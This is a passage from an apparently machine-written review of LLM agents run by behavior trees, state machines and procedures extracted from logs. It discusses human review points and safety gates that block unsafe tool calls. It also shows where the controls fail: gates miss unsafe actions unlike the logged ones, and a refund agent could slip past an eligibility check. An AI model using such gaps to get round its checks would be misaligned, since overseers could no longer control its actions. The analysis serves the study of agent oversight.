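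A reviewer can trace the transitions in such a machine, but a model interprets the conditions on them. The reviewer would have to replace any condition that controls whether a payment is made with a check of recorded tool results.

Some systems use model-written structures without review. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, the agent's own model extracts the steps and their dependencies from the task instructions, and nothing corrects the model's mistakes before the program starts using this structure to track progress.

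### Improvement by play

A game gives a model a cheap way to test its structures. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games*, describe PORTAL, which writes behavior trees for characters in shooting games that players have built on a platform owned by Tencent. It works in rounds:

1. A language model writes several trees in a short, indented notation. A simple one has the character shoot if an enemy is in view, and otherwise move towards an enemy.
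2. Characters play the game with each tree, and the program records results such as kills and deaths.
3. A vision-language model watches the match on an overhead map and rates qualities such as teamwork and control of territory.
4. The language model revises the trees using both kinds of feedback.

The game server loads the finished tree as a file and runs it without the language model, which avoids the delay of calling a model during play. A designer can read the file before it runs, but some actions, such as moving, use small neural networks that can't be read as rules.

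The evidence is limited. In two test runs that optimized the time between kills, the typical tree improved over the rounds, but Xu and colleagues report that the best trees performed consistently throughout. Writing several trees and keeping the best may therefore have mattered more than revising them. The published demonstrations show nine games at a time. Xu and colleagues say they tested many more, but they give no comparison with trees written by designers.

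The measurements also don't show whether an opponent is fun to play against, so someone still has to play against it before releasing the tree. Xu and colleagues propose that servers automatically generate opponents to match each player's skill, but players would then meet characters that no designer had reviewed.

### Growth during the run

In Choi, Kim and colleagues' *ReAcTree* (2026), the agent builds the tree as it works, starting from one node that has the whole goal, such as putting a pudding and a juice on the coffee table. At each step, the model in that node can act, reason, or expand the tree. To expand it, the model lists subgoals and chooses whether to connect them with a sequence, a fallback or a parallel node. Each subgoal gets its own model-driven node, which can expand the tree further.

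ReAcTree succeeded on 61% of 100 household tasks in a simulator, compared with 31% for a single ReAct loop. Both used Qwen 2.5 72B and stored the locations of objects they had seen. ReAcTree's success rate fell to 46% when it could use only sequence nodes, but removing only the parallel nodes made no difference. With LLaMA 3.1 70B, ReAcTree took almost twice as long as the ReAct loop on tasks that both solved.

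The tree follows the usual rules for success and failure, but the program doesn't keep ticking it from the root. An expanded node waits for its children to finish. If a refund agent worked this way, an expired identity check wouldn't interrupt the request to a supervisor.

Before a run, a person can review only the available actions and the three ways of connecting subgoals. The model usually divided these tasks up well enough. Choi and colleagues attributed only four of 39 failed runs to missing or wrong subgoals, and most of the others involved poor searches, mistakes in execution or vague instructions. However, ReAcTree cannot correct a bad set of subgoals once it has written them. If a refund agent left the identity check out of its tree, the shop would discover the omission only after the run, by reading the log.

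### Extraction from logs

#### Turning repeated work into code

Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system at Microsoft that handles tens of thousands of cloud network incidents a month. When a new kind of incident arrives, an agent investigates it freely but needs human approval to change anything. If it succeeds, the program extracts the tool calls, their order and the conditions for each branch. It replaces details such as device names with parameters and keeps the points where a human has to approve. The procedure then becomes more fixed as evidence accumulates:

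| Change | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| From a free agent to fixed steps, some of which call a model | 10 successful runs with no safety violations, and the same actions in at least 90% of runs |
| From fixed steps with model calls to code alone | 50 more successful runs, classifications by the model that are 99% consistent, a rule that covers every input seen so far, and a human review of the code |

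The procedure must also pass tests that the program generates from successful runs. After eight months, code alone handled about 45% of runs, fixed steps with model calls about 30%, and free agents 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. There was no comparison group, so other changes during those months may explain part of the savings.

The reviewer sees a short, explicit procedure with a record of use, which is much easier to judge than a model's first draft. But the criteria require this review only at the last stage, so steps that still call a model can be used without it.

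Malik argues that each stage is at least as safe as the one before because fixed code is easier to reproduce and check. It is, but it also repeats any mistake every time it runs. If the model always miscounts the days since delivery, its classifications will be consistent, but the rule extracted from them will be wrong. Fifty successes aren't conclusive either, because a procedure that fails in 5.8% of cases has a one in twenty chance of succeeding fifty times in a row.

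The system also returns a procedure to an earlier stage when the procedure fails. After a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, the code for one step could no longer read it. The system gave that step back to a model, then restored the fully coded version after a series of successful runs.

#### Describing what agents do

A structure extracted from logs need not be suitable for controlling an agent. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use one to describe agents and predict their failures. Their method first reduces each run to a list of activities, such as tool names and types of message:

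1. It combines the lists into a tree in which runs share a branch for as long as they begin the same way.
2. It merges all the points that follow the same activity into one state. A set of *n* activities therefore gives *n* + 1 states, including the start.
3. It drops transitions that occurred only once, unless a state has no other exit.

Twelve collections of logs produced machines with 7 to 43 states, each in a fraction of a second.

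The merging would make such a machine a poor controller for refunds. If the logs contain only tool names, the state after `check_eligibility` has one transition to `issue_refund`, learned from eligible customers, and another to an explanation, learned from ineligible ones. The machine doesn't record the result of the check, so it would allow a refund whether or not the customer was eligible. If the mistake with the headphones had happened twice, the machine would also contain a direct transition from a customer's message to a payment.

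In the experiments, how closely a run fitted the state machine predicted whether it would succeed no better than chance. Cho and colleagues got much better predictions from details such as how often a run visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how unusual its transitions were. For complete runs on telecom support tasks, a randomly chosen failed run received a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time. When coding agents were a quarter of the way through their runs, the figure was about 66%, which makes it harder to stop a bad run early.

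In customer service tests, one machine built from the logs of four models fitted the runs of all four. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behavior more than the model does. *Taxi* (2026) found clear differences in how models inspected code for vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro often reached a verdict right after reading the suspicious code, while Claude and DeepSeek tended to consult a tool with known vulnerability patterns first. Both findings can be true if models have the same transitions but use them at different rates. A company that extracts a procedure from one model's logs should therefore retest it after changing models.

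### Gated behavior trees

In *Traversal-as-Policy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) use logs to build a structure that controls the agent. They call it a gated behavior tree, although it works more like a map of routes that have succeeded. Its nodes are pieces of work, and it has no sequences, fallbacks or ticks.

#### From logs to a tree

The logs come from agents working in OpenHands, an open platform that runs them in a sandbox. The program builds the tree in four stages:

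1. **Cutting the logs into macros.** A macro is a series of tool calls with one purpose, such as inspecting a failing test and opening the file it refers to. Coded rules start a new macro when, for example, the agent changes a file, starts a process or moves to another website. A model only writes a short description of each macro.
2. **Merging successful runs.** The program adds each run to the tree as a path. It reuses an existing node only if the two macros used the same kinds of tools and resources, and their usage statistics and descriptions are also similar.
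3. **Adding gates.** When a run breaks a safety rule, the program replays it to find the shortest series of calls that causes the violation. A model then writes a coded check to block such calls, and the program attaches it to the macros involved or applies it everywhere.
4. **Repairing the tree.** For each failed task, a stronger model finds the earliest point where another choice might have helped. The program copies in the next macro from a similar run that succeeded, then tests the change on old runs.

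#### Matching a proposal to a node

At the start of a task, the program compares the request with descriptions of 21 families of tasks. If none is similar enough, the agent works without the tree. Otherwise, the model proposes its next step in words, and the program compares the proposal with the children of the current node:

- At a similarity of 0.78 or more, the program moves to the best match.
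- From 0.70 to 0.78, it also moves there, but marks the step for later inspection.
- Below 0.70, it lets the model explore freely for a limited time and counts the whole task as outside the tree's coverage.

After a match, the model carries out only the selected macro. Gates check each high-risk call, such as deleting a file or sending data over the network.

If the agent gets stuck, the program looks for a route through the tree to the end of a similar successful run. Moving to a macro costs

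1 + λ × risk

where λ is 0.5 and the risk level depends on what the macro touches. Suppose one route has two macros with a risk level of 3, and another has four with a risk level of 0. The shorter route costs 2 × (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 5 and the longer one costs 4, so the program takes the longer one. If λ were 0, it would take the shorter one. On SWE-bench Verified, adding recovery raised success from 70.2% to 73.6%.

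#### Gates that never readmit a rejected case

The program may replace a gate only if the new version rejects every logged unsafe case that the old one rejected. The new version must also block no more than 1% of a sample of harmless cases, or 2% if the gate belongs to a particular macro. Most gates are plain code that reads facts such as file paths and web domains. Others use a small safety model to judge content, so their answers can be wrong.

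This rule prevents a later repair from undoing an earlier safety fix. It covers only the logged cases, so an unsafe action unlike them may still get through. The gates also read only the last four high-risk calls within the current macro, so a gate on `issue_refund` couldn't detect an identity check from earlier in the conversation unless the shop added that fact to the gate's input.

Because the automatic repair process never readmits a case, it cannot relax an old gate when the rules change. If the shop logged refunds after 41 days as violations and then extended its refund period to 60 days, the old gate would keep rejecting them. As gates accumulate, they can also block many harmless actions. If 50 gates each blocked a different 1% of harmless actions, together they would block half.

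#### Results with the same model

Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o with and without the tree on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o is an old model, so the comparison between the rows matters more than the scores.

| System | Success | Runs with a violation | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 34.6% | 2.8% | 208,000 |
| With the general gates | 38.8% | 0.8% | 196,000 |
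| With the first tree | 50.2% | 0.4% | 148,000 |
| With the repaired tree | 73.6% | 0.2% | 126,000 |

The gates alone reduced the number of runs with violations from 14 to 4, and the tree produced most of the gain in success. The same model did the tasks throughout, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, diagnosed the failures for the repaired tree, so part of the last gain may come from its work.

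Shorter prompts also helped. The model received a list of the macros it had completed and a short summary of the current situation instead of the full history. When Li and colleagues gave it the history, the success rate was 60.6% even with the longest context they tested.

The tree covered 430 of the 500 tasks, and 80.2% of those succeeded. GPT-4o with only the general gates solved 39.8% of the same 430, so the higher success rate was not only due to the tree covering easy tasks. On the 70 tasks outside its coverage, success was 32.9%, the same as without the tree. The tree therefore doesn't help with a new kind of task until someone adds suitable logs. The coverage test measures only similarity, so it can miss an unusual request that resembles an ordinary one.

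#### An unexplained result on GPQA

Li and colleagues tested the repaired tree in three ways, leaving different material out of its construction each time. Besides SWE-bench, they used WebArena, a set of website tasks, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Material kept out of the tree | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole benchmark | 73.6% | 66.9% | 87.3% |
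| One fifth of the tasks at a time | 63.1% | 65.1% | 63.0% |
| Whole code projects, websites or scientific fields | 68.8% | 59.1% | 86.8% |

On GPQA, the score with the tree was 24 points lower in the second test than in the first, even though the second should be the easiest because the tree can draw on other tasks from the same benchmark. GPT-4o without the tree also did worse in the second test, but only by about 5 points.

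The third test also built its tree from part of GPQA and reached 86.8%, so a shortage of logs doesn't explain the gap. The appendices state each test's purpose but don't discuss the gap.

The lower figure is easier to believe. In the first test, GPT-4o correctly answered 97.9% of the GPQA questions that the tree covered. A good order of steps can prevent calculation slips, but it can't supply scientific knowledge that the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues got only 60% from GPT-4o on a harder subset of GPQA, although their system could search the web and run code. The high scores could come from leaked answers or from an error in scoring or reporting, and the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell.

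The same doubt applies to the 73.6% on SWE-bench, which comes from the same kind of test as the 87.3%. The more cautious figure is 63.1%, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o alone in that test. That would still be a large gain, but it needs independent replication.

### Freezing the structure or letting it change

If people review a structure and then freeze it, a check of its paths stays valid for every later run. In STAGE, a model drafted the graph, and people reviewed and froze it. But the world can change while the structure stays the same, as happened to Malik's coded procedure after the firmware update.

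A structure that changes between runs has to be checked again after each change. Programs can do much of the checking by searching for unsafe paths and replaying old runs, but they find only problems that someone has described or that have already occurred. A person has to look for other problems, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tree becomes harder to audit as it grows.

If the model writes the structure during the run, nobody can check it in time. The gate at the payment service still blocks unauthorised refunds, but it can't make the agent send a required notice. The program would have to enforce that by keeping the case open until the notice had gone out.

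A company can also keep several reviewed structures and let a model choose among them. Xu and colleagues propose this for PORTAL, where a small network would switch between finished trees as the game changes. The shop could have separate procedures for ordinary returns, faulty goods and gifts. People could review each procedure in advance, but the model might still pick the wrong one for a customer.
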